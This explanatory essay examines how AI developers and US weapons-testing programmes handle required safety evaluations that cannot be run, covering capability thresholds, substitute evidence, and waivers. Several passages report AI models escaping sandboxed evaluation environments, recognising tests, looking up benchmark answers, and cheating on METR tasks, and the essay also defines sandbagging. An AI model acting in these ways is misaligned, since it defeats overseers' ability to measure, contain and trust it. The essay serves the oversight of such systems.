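# Revising or relaxing safety thresholds when a required evaluation cannot be run

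## What a required evaluation protects, and what can change when it cannot be run

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could take over the work of a junior AI researcher. The model had done so well on most of the automated tests for this ability that the scores were no longer very informative. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, the company based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

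Many safety rules allow a product to go ahead if it passes a specified test. Sometimes nobody can run the test. It may be too dangerous or take too long, the thing being tested may be beyond what the instruments can measure, or people may no longer trust the result. Buyers of weapons and regulators of medicines, aircraft, reactors and buildings have all had to decide what to do in this situation, and AI developers now face the same decision. They can look for other evidence, change the passing score, or accept more risk than before. These options are very different, though any of them might be called "updating the threshold".

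### The test and the standard behind it

A required evaluation is a test that a law, a contract or a company's published policy requires before a product goes ahead. For example, before selling a new car model, the manufacturer drives one into a barrier at a set speed with a dummy full of sensors in the driver's seat. The rule exists so that a person in that seat would probably survive a crash of that sort, and this level of safety is the underlying standard. The pass mark is the result that counts as meeting the standard on this particular test. For the car, it might be an upper limit on the force that the sensors in the dummy's head record.

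Replacing a crash-test dummy with a newer one changes the test. If the new sensors read ten per cent higher, the engineer has to raise the limit by ten per cent to keep the standard the same. A regulator lowers the standard by accepting a one-in-five chance of death in such a crash instead of one in ten, whether or not the dummy changes.

Unlike the car maker, who wants to show that the car has a good property, an AI developer running dangerous-capability tests wants to show that the model lacks a bad one, so a low score is reassuring. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as access limits, filters, monitoring and security against theft. To rule out a threshold is to show, with stated confidence, that the model is below it.

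The threshold for Opus 4.6 was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. That is hard to measure without giving the model the job, so Anthropic had built smaller tasks that a model with this ability should manage. In one of them, the model had to speed up a kernel, a small piece of code that does heavy arithmetic on an AI chip. To pass, it had to make the kernel 100 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need around 8 hours to reach 200 times and around 40 hours to reach 300 times. Opus 4.6 averaged more than 100 times. Its best run reached 190 times with the company's standard scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps) and 427 times with an experimental one.

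Another test, for a lower threshold, used 45 hard programming problems, and the mark was solving half of them. Opus 4.6 fell just short, solving 21.24 on average. The model passed most of the marks for the harder ability but not the mark for an easier one, which suggests that scores on either test track the underlying ability only loosely.

A model can therefore exceed a test's pass mark without crossing a capability threshold. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had exceeded the marks on most of its tests but had not crossed the threshold, because the threshold requires competence over long, messy projects and the tests mostly covered short tasks. These conclusions are consistent, since a score below the mark helped rule out the threshold but a score above it left the question open. But a developer whose model exceeds the marks has lost its evidence of safety, and needs to find other evidence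 or act without it.

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer shows how capable they are. Other tests never had a clear passing score or a consequence tied to the result. On a set of unusual biology questions from the organisation SecureBio, Opus 4.6 scored about 60%, against 14% for biology PhDs on a subset of the questions, and Anthropic wrote that it was unclear what the passing score should be. The company's policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. Opus 4.6 scored roughly 100% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and no rule attached a consequence to that score.

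### How a threshold triggers safeguards

A developer sets a threshold before any of its models reaches it, tests new models to see how close they are, and strengthens its safeguards if one is close enough. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the original idea as "if-then commitments" and argues that developers should honour a threshold even when crossing it doesn't seem to count. People in a rush to release a model will find reasons why it doesn't count, and the point of committing in advance is to take that decision away from them.

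Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the steps most plainly. Google first identifies the main routes by which a model could lead to severe harm and defines each threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model would need for one of them. It then runs "early warning evaluations" on its models. Because a model might reach a threshold between rounds of testing, Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below it. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses it more closely, with outside experts where needed, and prepares a response plan. Most of these plans focus on security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and on measures such as monitoring, user verification and training the model to refuse. Once a model reaches the threshold itself, Google's staff must also write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable,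 and a governance body must accept the risk before general release.

A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied to Opus 4.6, the company could release a model if its abilities were far enough below the threshold, or if they were above it and the required safeguards were in place. The evaluation is used to determine which condition applies, so a developer that can no longer run it does not know which one the model must meet.

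### Who requires these tests

Companies mostly require these evaluations of themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with published policies, nine of which include capability thresholds, among them OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act also built on company frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

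The European and Californian provisions both leave the choice of thresholds to the developer. An AI developer that can't run a required evaluation has often written the rule it can't satisfy, whereas a car maker that can't run a crash test has to go to a regulator.

Some developers have also avoided committing to particular tests. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* likewise has no fixed set of evaluations for every model. This is understandable in a young science, but it makes it harder to say when a required evaluation "could not be run". It is clear whether a specific test, such as a crash test, took place, but when a policy requires only an assessment of some kind, staff can nearly always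 produce one.

### Five responses to a missing test

The simplest response is to hold the model back until someone repairs or replaces the test. Of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. But waiting can cause a developer to fall behind its competitors. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic announced it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to allow time for stronger safety and security measures. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. A developer waiting for a new test may not know how long the delay will last.

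Alternatively, the developer can use substitute evidence, meaning other tests, models, analysis or expert judgement in place of the test it could not run. Anthropic's staff survey was an example. Google allows for such evidence in advance by letting its alert thresholds draw on expert assessments as well as test results. When assessing whether AI is speeding up AI research, Google may also look at its own rate of progress, because it reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into such research than it does.

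If some test still gives a usable reading, the developer can move the pass mark in either direction. Google may adjust an alert threshold when AI is advancing so fast that the safety buffer has become too thin, and it may also reset a threshold that a model has reached while still far from the real danger. The buffer between the pass mark and the danger line is called a guard band when its size reflects the uncertainty of the measurement. Moving the pass mark does not help on a fully saturated test, because no pass mark can separate models that all get full marks.

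A developer can also treat the model as over the threshold instead of trying to prove that it is below. This precautionary classification suits cases where the developer cannot rule out a crossing but has not shown one either. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it still wrote only that Astra "may" meet the threshold, but it gave this as one of its reasons for strengthening safeguards at every stage of training. Meta's rules include something similar. A model can fall into the top risk class partly because it brings new catastrophic risks that Meta cannot bound with current methods, and Meta counts losing the ability to evaluate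 a model's safety before deployment as a catastrophic outcome in itself.

Anthropic held that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but still wrote the risk report that crossing it would have required, so that compliance would not depend on what its *Sabotage Risk Report* calls "difficult and subjective assessments". In November 2026 it went further and declared a reworded threshold for automated research met because of what it expected from future models, though it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the two documents side by side.

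The remaining response is to lower the underlying standard and accept more danger than the old rule allowed. A change in Anthropic's policy is close to an example. The company used to commit to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that the world may end up less safe if careful developers pause while careless ones continue. This argument is about competitors, so a better evaluation would not have answered it.

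In some fields, a developer needs a waiver to do any of this without the required test. A waiver is formal permission from an official with the authority to grant it. The waiver requirement determines who decides whether the developer can go ahead, but the official still has to choose what, if anything, will replace the test.

### Which responses relax the rule

Revising a threshold or pass mark means changing it in any way, whether approval becomes harder, easier or neither. A revision relaxes the threshold if it lets through a product or model that the old rule would have stopped.

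| Response | Does it relax the rule? | What happens to the underlying standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | No | Stays the same |
| Use substitute evidence | Yes, if the substitute misses dangerous models that the old test would have caught | Stays the same on paper |
| Move the pass mark | Only if the new mark is easier to meet | Stays the same if the new mark matches the same level of danger |
| Treat the model as over the line | No | Stays the same |
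| Lower the underlying standard | Yes | Falls |

Accepting substitute evidence is probably the easiest way to relax a rule without noticing. Suppose the old test would have flagged 95 of every 100 models that exceed the safety threshold, and the substitute flags 70 (the numbers are invented). Then 30 dangerous models get through instead of 5, even though nobody has changed the threshold or the pass mark.

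Treating a model as having crossed a threshold never relaxes requirements, but how many it adds depends on what the policy requires above that threshold. The threshold for automating a junior researcher required a security standard and a written case that the company had addressed the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Opus 4.6 already met the security standard, as Anthropic notes, so the written case was the only added precaution. If the required safeguards don't yet exist, the same classification can block a release.

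A developer can also relax a pass mark without changing the underlying standard. For example, a mark of 100 on the kernel task might stop a model that is excellent at kernels but very poor at everything else a researcher does. Raising the mark would let that model through, which counts as relaxing under the definition above, without making people less safe. The developer would have to show that the old mark was stopping harmless models and that the new one still stops dangerous ones. Both are claims about the test that evidence can settle. Lowering the standard, by contrast, requires a reason why people should now bear more risk, and a test that has stopped working is not such a reason.

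## Checking that the evaluation really cannot be run

A developer who says that a required evaluation cannot be run may only mean that it would be slow or expensive. A car maker with a cracked crash barrier can't test a car this week, but it can repair the barrier or rent another company's and launch the car later, so launching on schedule without the test would be a choice. Someone should check the claim before the developer looks for substitute evidence or changes the safety threshold, because a developer in a hurry will find it easy to believe that a test is impossible.

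AI developers and outside evaluators ran into several kinds of obstacles to testing in 2026. Some of the tests were not required evaluations, but the same obstacles could stop a required one.

### Illegal tests and late results

The most direct way to find out whether an AI model helps beginners make a biological weapon would be to ask beginners to make one. That is a crime, and more money or time would not change this, so researchers have to use safer laboratory tasks that require some of the same skills.

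In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 laboratory novices attempt such tasks, some with help from AI models and some without. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the others. If the groups were about the same size, that is roughly four people against five. With so few finishers, the trial could have missed a real effect, though this is a problem of statistics rather than timing.

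The timing was a problem too. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and the paper came out about half a year after the trial ended, in the month when Anthropic was deciding what to do about Opus 4.6. A finding that a model couldn't help a novice in the summer is fairly weak evidence about a much stronger model released the following winter.

But a late result is different from an illegal test, because the developer sets the release date. It can start a trial on an early version of the model or hold back the finished model until the trial ends. A company that runs its own trial can also look at the data as soon as the last participant finishes, which here would have saved most of the half-year. Lateness is a good excuse only if the result would have come too late even if the developer had started early and delayed the release by a reasonable amount.

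Anthropic lists such trials among the evidence it uses to assess its models, so they can evidently fit into a release schedule. Its system card for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, 2026, calls them uplift trials, meaning studies of how much a model helps people do something. The card says that Anthropic may omit them for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would probably not change its assessment of the risk.

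This is a decision not to run a test, and it seems reasonable if the developer already knows that the new model is weaker than one it has assessed. Establishing this took some judgement for Opus 5, because it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on automated chemical and biological tests, and slightly better on some of them. Anthropic relied on further evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this area.

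A developer can also skip a test whose result would change nothing. Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It gave Opus 5 the safeguards for that threshold anyway, so a precise answer mattered less. Outsiders are more likely to challenge a developer who says a test wasn't worth running than one who says it was impossible.

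### No safe place to run the test

To find out whether a model can break into computer systems, evaluators have to let it try in an environment it can't escape. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes how models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside systems or took other unapproved actions on them during 2026. Both companies stopped some of their evaluations as a result.

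Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from July 23. The Opus 5 system card, published the next day, still reported five cyber evaluations and tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The halt therefore seems to have come too late to leave a gap in the evidence on that model, but it could have left one for a model due a few weeks later. Separately, Anthropic temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

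After an incident in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each piece of work separately to decide whether it could resume. As of August 18, many training and evaluation jobs for Astra had not yet moved to a more secure environment, and OpenAI was moving its safety and alignment work first.

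A second halt followed an incident on September 20. OpenAI paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The pause was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap in its network controls was closed and had attacked its own defences to look for other gaps. The Chinese technology site IT之家, reporting on a safety post that OpenAI published on November 18, says the halt lasted 11 days. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) gives the same figure and says that work resumed on October 1. The 11 days therefore seem to be counted from the day of the incident, so the wider pause, which OpenAI decided on afterwards, may have been a little shorter.

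OpenAI stopped training and tool use as well as evaluation, which makes it easier to believe that danger was the real reason. An environment that can't safely hold a model during a test can't safely hold the same model with the same tools during training either. A developer that suspended only the test would have to explain why the test alone was too dangerous.

Making an environment safe enough is expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that the work had caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, and estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitored. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company later said its pause had also hurt it competitively, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A developer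 shouldn't attribute all of this to the evaluation, though, because it already needs a secure environment to train the model.

The obstacle may also apply to only one version of the test. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, using a stored copy of the web instead. Many tests of how well a model finds information could probably use a stored copy too. When the repair takes 11 days, a developer can wait for it, which is much easier to defend than a new threshold.

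### Tests that models have outgrown

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reports a model's ability as a time horizon. It collects tasks, works out how long each takes a skilled person, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon has about an even chance on tasks that take an expert two hours.

METR needs long tasks to measure a long time horizon, but only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person more than 16 hours. In May 2026 METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. With only five tasks, passing or failing one more changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. Estimates for tasks longer than these five depend on extending a curve that METR fitted mostly to shorter tasks.

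When METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. The lowest figure is within the range METR can measure and the other two are far outside it, so the tests couldn't even establish whether the model was too capable for them to measure. If a developer's policy had set a threshold at 40 hours, about a week of work, the same runs would have put the model either well below it or far above it.

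A developer could fix part of this cheaply by deciding before the test how to count cheating and by closing the loopholes that make cheating possible. Adding longer tasks would cost more. If three experts each completed 50 new 40-hour tasks to time them, they would spend 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's working time, and writing the tasks would add to that. A large AI company can pay for this work but could not complete it in the week before a release.

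Whether a developer "could not" measure its model often depends on when we ask. Anyone who plots the rising scores from one model to the next can see them approaching the top of a test well before they reach it. In its best run on the kernel task, Opus 4.6 beat the speed-up that Anthropic expected from 40 hours of expert work. The company then needed a harder test, which it would have had to start building much earlier. We can fairly ask when the developer first saw the scores approaching the top, and what it did then.

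Even an early start may not be enough. Measuring how long people take to do a month-long task requires at least a month, and models may improve so much in the meantime that the new tests are out of date by the time they are ready. In that case the developer really can't build the test in time, though it can still say so before it trains the next model.

### Models that recognise the test

Some evaluations test how a model behaves rather than what it can do. An evaluator might invent a workplace in which the model could secretly sabotage a project, and watch whether it does. If the model works out that the workplace is invented, its good behaviour may show only how it acts when it thinks someone is watching.

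Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk, and mainly disagreed about whether the company's alignment assessment (its tests for hidden or unwanted goals) was sensitive enough. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more of the same kind.

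METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It was reasonable for a reviewer to use that evidence in March, but the people deciding in February whether to release the model could not have had it, because it came from the release.

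A test that the model recognises can still be informative. If a model sabotages the invented project even though it suspects a test, that result is alarming. But a reassuring result loses its value, and developers rely on reassuring results to conclude that a model has not reached a threshold.

Recognizing a test of ability can raise or lower a model's score. During a search task in September, an OpenAI model guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public benchmark, and searched a stored copy of the benchmark's data for the answer. A high score reached that way would overstate the model's skill at searching. A model could also do badly on purpose to seem harmless, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic says it found no cases of sandbagging when it monitored the use of Opus 5 inside the company.

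A developer that says it cannot run an evaluation because the model recognizes tests should be able to report how often this happens and what it has done to address the problem. METR recommended that Anthropic investigate test recognition more deeply, along with the possibility that the model was disguising its reasoning. Evaluators can make test scenarios more realistic, or examine the model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test. The Opus 5 system card includes analyses of the model's internals in its discussion of how far to trust the alignment results.

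None of this can prove that a model believed a test was real, and more capable models will probably be better at telling the difference. More money and time may do less to remove this obstacle than any other except the legal ban on making weapons. It is also easy to exaggerate, since nearly any reassuring test result could be dismissed on the same grounds. A developer is inconsistent if it trusts its tests when the results are good and brings up test recognition only when a test becomes inconvenient.

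### Evaluators without enough time or access

Sometimes the test works and the evaluators know how to run it, but the developer doesn't give them what they need. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some assessments get more than 20 working days, which gives evaluators time to design tests for the particular model, fix mistakes and run the tests again.

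Access matters as much as time, because evaluators with less access are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Outside evaluators often have only black-box access, which lets them ask the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to different words. White-box access lets them inspect the whole model and train it further. If evaluators can use only the commercial version, its safeguards may hide what the model can do, or limits on the number of questions may leave too few runs for a reliable result. Reading the model's written reasoning helps evaluators tell whether it is refusing a task or can't do it.

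Developers have real reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. An evaluator could leak the model's design or ways around its safeguards, and company staff have to spend time supervising the visit. Charnock and colleagues think that methods from other industries can deal with most of this, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and a staff member assigned to help the evaluators. They concede that some technical tools for protecting secrets are not yet efficient enough for very large models. Even so, it is hard to accept a five-day limit on access as a reason why a test could not be run when the developer set that limit.

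In November 2026, OpenAI let in staff from four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that Apollo has a team of six there for four months. This is a broader study of training and internal use rather than a test before a single release, but it suggests that a developer can give outsiders months of access when it wants to.

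The access still has limits. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the public radio network NPR that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) includes both statements. The assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. If OpenAI refuses and a question goes unanswered as a result, that is the result of the company's decision.

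### How to check the claim

The developer should start by writing down what would make the test possible, in enough detail to estimate the cost. For example, it could list "fifty tasks of about 40 hours each", "a network with no route to the internet" or "four more weeks for the outside team", rather than "better evaluations", which is too vague. If nothing would make the test possible, as when it would require making a real weapon, the developer can go straight to substitute evidence.

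Otherwise it should estimate the cost and the delay, and compare them with the harm the test is meant to prevent. Expense alone is a weak reason to skip a test. Under US law on weapons testing, for instance, the standard is whether a test would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical", so a high cost is not enough. A month's delay is easy to justify if the test could reveal that a model helps people make biological weapons, but much harder to justify if the model already has every safeguard that a bad result would require.

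The next question is whether the developer could have foreseen the obstacle. The answer doesn't change what is possible today, but it should affect who bears the consequences. If a developer could escape a test by neglecting it until release week, it would have an incentive to do so. A developer that ignored the warning signs should therefore accept a delay rather than ask the public to accept more risk. If the obstacle was a real surprise, the case for going ahead on other evidence is stronger, provided that work on the missing test begins at once.

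During its halt in September, for example, OpenAI knew it could resume once it had closed the gap in its network controls and tested its defences further, which took 11 days. The obstacle was at least partly foreseeable, because the July incident had already shown that its models could get out. When OpenAI set its own AI agents to attack its training environments, they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet.

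Nobody outside OpenAI confirmed that it was safe to start again. Exame points out that OpenAI itself judged the protections good enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal advisory group may review such decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both groups may be independent of the team that wants to release the model, but they still belong to the organisation that benefits from the release.

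The person who confirms that a test can't be run should not gain from skipping it, and should know enough to suggest a way of running it. Outside evaluators who have tried the test are good candidates, since they know whether they lacked time, access or a workable method. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows something close to this. Apollo's published reports will list the questions it could not assess, and OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

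## How US government programmes give permission to go without a test

When a test can't be run, AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether their models may go ahead without it. In US government programmes, a named official usually decides, and has to establish certain facts before granting a waiver. The better rules also require a plan for replacing the test, and a few set a date when the waiver expires.

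### The law on shooting at new weapons

In the 1980s the US Army was buying the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, which carries soldiers into battle. According to the National Research Council's *Origin of Testing Requirements*, many people came to believe that nobody had properly tested whether the vehicle and the soldiers inside would survive a hit. Congress responded in 1986 with a live-fire testing law, now section 4172 of Title 10 of the US Code.

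The law applies to major vehicles, aircraft and other weapon systems that have features to protect their users. The Pentagon may build a small first batch of such a system, but it can't build more until testers have fired at it with munitions an enemy would probably use. The system must be "configured for combat", which means loaded with all the fuel, explosives and other dangerous materials it would carry in a real fight, because a vehicle that survives a shell with an empty fuel tank may burn with a full one. Testers look mainly at the likely casualties among the users. They test missiles and major munitions by firing them at realistic targets to see how much damage they do.

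The tests have to come early enough for engineers to fix any weakness in the design, and the Secretary of Defense must report the results to Congress before full production.

The Secretary can waive the tests after determining that they would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical". He or she must certify this to Congress, normally before Milestone B, the decision to begin full development of the system. If a programme starts at a later stage, the certification must follow as soon as practicable.

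The deadline matters because the Secretary must grant the waiver before development begins, when nobody knows how the weapon would perform in the test. The Secretary therefore can't use a waiver to rescue a weapon that seems likely to fail. The Pentagon also still has time to plan other tests, and it hasn't yet spent so much that going without a waiver would be very painful.

Along with the certification, the Secretary must send a report that assesses the alternatives and explains how the Pentagon will judge the system's survivability without the full test. Since 1994 the law has described one such alternative for vehicles and aircraft. Testers must fire at components and larger sections of the system instead of the complete vehicle or aircraft, and analysts combine the results with design studies, computer models and combat data.

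The check on the Secretary is limited. The Secretary sends the certification to Congress but doesn't need its approval, although Congress can object, change the law or withhold money. The Secretary also runs the department that wants the weapon, but is well above the programme office, whose staff depend on the success of a single system. The President can suspend the whole law in time of war or mobilisation.

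A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, 4171, covers operational testing, which shows whether a weapon works when ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. An independent official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, must approve the test plans and their funding in writing. Afterwards the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress and the Secretary of Defense receive identical reports, and the Pentagon can't decide on full production until the report has arrived. The manufacturer's employees can't take part in the test unless the Pentagon plans to have them operate or maintain the weapon in combat.

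Section 4171 has no waiver like the one for live-fire tests. Under this section, an assessment based exclusively on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents doesn't count as operational testing, but testers can still use simulations to design a field test or interpret its results. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) also concluded that simulation is not a substitute for an operational test.

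The section does allow one small waiver. The Director normally can't hire an outside adviser who has worked on the weapon being tested, but may do so after determining in writing that there are enough steps to keep the adviser impartial. The Pentagon's Inspector General then reviews every such waiver. This precaution takes little effort and gives the Director a reason to write a justification that will hold up under review.

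### How the F-22 missed its deadline

The Air Force's F-22 fighter passed Milestone II, the equivalent decision at the time, in June 1991. The Air Force had not asked for a waiver and, as far as the National Research Council's committee could tell, had never planned to fire at a complete F-22 loaded with fuel and weapons. The Air Force estimated that this would cost about $250 million, and the test would have destroyed aircraft it needed for other purposes. It planned to fire at parts of the aircraft instead and believed this was enough, partly because the Pentagon's own guidelines on the law were unclear.

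James O'Bryon, who ran live-fire testing at the Pentagon, met the head of the F-22 programme office, Brigadier General James Fain, around the time of the milestone. O'Bryon came away thinking that the full test was planned. In October, Fain wrote to the Air Force Secretary's office that Pentagon lawyers considered the full test mandatory, and recommended asking for a waiver. The Secretary of Defense had lost the power to grant one four months earlier.

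Nobody seems to have told O'Bryon about it. In August 1992 he complained to the Air Force that its plan "falls seriously short of the requirements of the law" and that nobody had fixed it in more than a year. Meanwhile, the Air Force and some Pentagon officials hoped that an earlier National Research Council committee might advise Congress to weaken the requirement. In January 1993 that committee instead confirmed that the law required the full test unless the Secretary waived it.

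On October 8, 1993, the Pentagon's general counsel asked Congress for a law allowing a retroactive waiver. The appendices to the National Research Council's *Live Fire Testing of the F-22* (1995) reproduce her letter. Her only reason was that the cost of an F-22 made the test both unreasonably expensive and impractical. That argument is weak because the law requires both conditions, and a high price establishes at most one of them. One clause of the draft bill enclosed with the letter said "unreasonably expensive or impractical", where the law has "and". That may have been a slip, but it would be much easier for a Secretary to justify a waiver by showing only one of the two.

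The alternative plan was better than the finding. The Air Force would test materials first, then fire at selected components and larger sections, and use the results in the design. Officials from the Secretary's office would comment on the plans, watch the tests and receive the data. The draft bill also required the Air Force to supply test parts that were large and realistic enough, and to pay for the tests from the F-22's budget.

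Congress didn't pass the bill but asked the National Research Council to study the arguments on each side. The council's committee began work in December 1994.

The National Research Council committee recommended permitting the waiver. Testers could destroy very few complete aircraft, so they would see the effects of only a few of the almost unlimited number of possible shots. Even the most realistic ground test would also differ from a hit in flight. The committee expected testers to learn more for the same effort by firing many shots at components and sections.

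The best argument for testing a complete aircraft was that it might reveal something nobody had thought to look for, such as a fire spreading from one system to another in a way that separate tests could never show. So the committee recommended that the Air Force also test large sections of real F-22s, taken from damaged aircraft for example, as the Navy was doing with versions of its F-18. The Navy didn't expect surprises from these tests, but believed that "something is always learned". The committee accepted that the results would probably come too late to change the first production aircraft.

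The committee also dealt with cost more carefully than the Pentagon had. The $250 million was less than 0.5% of the total cost of the F-22 programme, so it was hard to call the test unaffordable. The committee said it wouldn't spend the money on a full test even if somebody provided it, because other tests would be more useful. This is a much stronger reason for a waiver than the price of the aircraft. However, the committee admitted that it had no mature method for comparing the costs and benefits of different tests, so its conclusion rested heavily on expert judgement.

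The committee said that the waiver should reinforce the need for thorough testing of the aircraft's parts, and it found several gaps in the existing plan. The Air Force had planned no live-fire tests of direct hits on important structural members near the tail. Its limits on the aircraft's vulnerability did not take into account the weapons on board, and its analysis did not properly account for how easily the hydraulic and cooling fluids would burn. The committee recommended specific tests or analyses to address each gap.

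The F-22 probably deserved a waiver, but the Air Force handled the request badly. It asked Congress for retroactive approval after the aircraft had been in full development for more than two years, when insisting on the test would have been far more disruptive than in early 1991.

The committee was puzzled that the programme office hadn't asked for a waiver before the milestone as a precaution. It suspected that the armed services disliked submitting such requests. The earlier committee had noticed the same reluctance and recommended that "no stigma" attach to using the process. In any organisation, if asking for a waiver looks like an admission of failure, managers have an incentive to argue instead that the rule doesn't apply to them, which they can do without certification, an alternative plan or outside review.

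### The Pentagon's testing office since 2025

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also oversees live-fire testing, so it is best placed to notice whether a programme has carried out its alternative plan. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes him as saying that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

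Before the order, the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Tables in the GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, show 30 posts in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026. The number of weapons programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. That works out at about two programmes per civilian post before the cuts, nearly six at the lowest point and about four in January. Some of the posts are administrative, so the number of programmes per person assessing weapons is higher.

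These staff told the GAO that they had taken on extra programmes, sometimes in areas they didn't know well. For about two months they also had trouble getting test data, because the order had stopped work on an outside institute's contract to manage the data. They thought the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

The GAO did not identify a weapon to which this had happened, but that is only mildly reassuring because an office with fewer experts will find fewer faults.

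Hegseth's case for speed has some merit, because soldiers waiting for a better weapon are in danger too. In a November 2025 speech, he said that he wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". But a weapon with an undiscovered fault adds to operational risk. Whether speed is worth it depends on the particular weapon and test, and a waiver process is meant to make somebody work that out.

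A programme can also avoid a test without getting a waiver. The Pentagon's fast route for buying new weapons, the middle tier of acquisition, skips many of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog* (2026) reports that the testing office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on this route as of February 2026. Staff were worried that the armed services could use it to get out of operational and live-fire tests. If the services did, no Secretary would have to find that a test was impractical or tell Congress how the Pentagon planned to replace it. The GAO suggested that lawmakers consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

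Outsiders also now have a harder time following the office's findings. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website, including some that had been there for years. An official said the office removed them because foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is real, but removing reports that anyone could already have copied offers limited protection.

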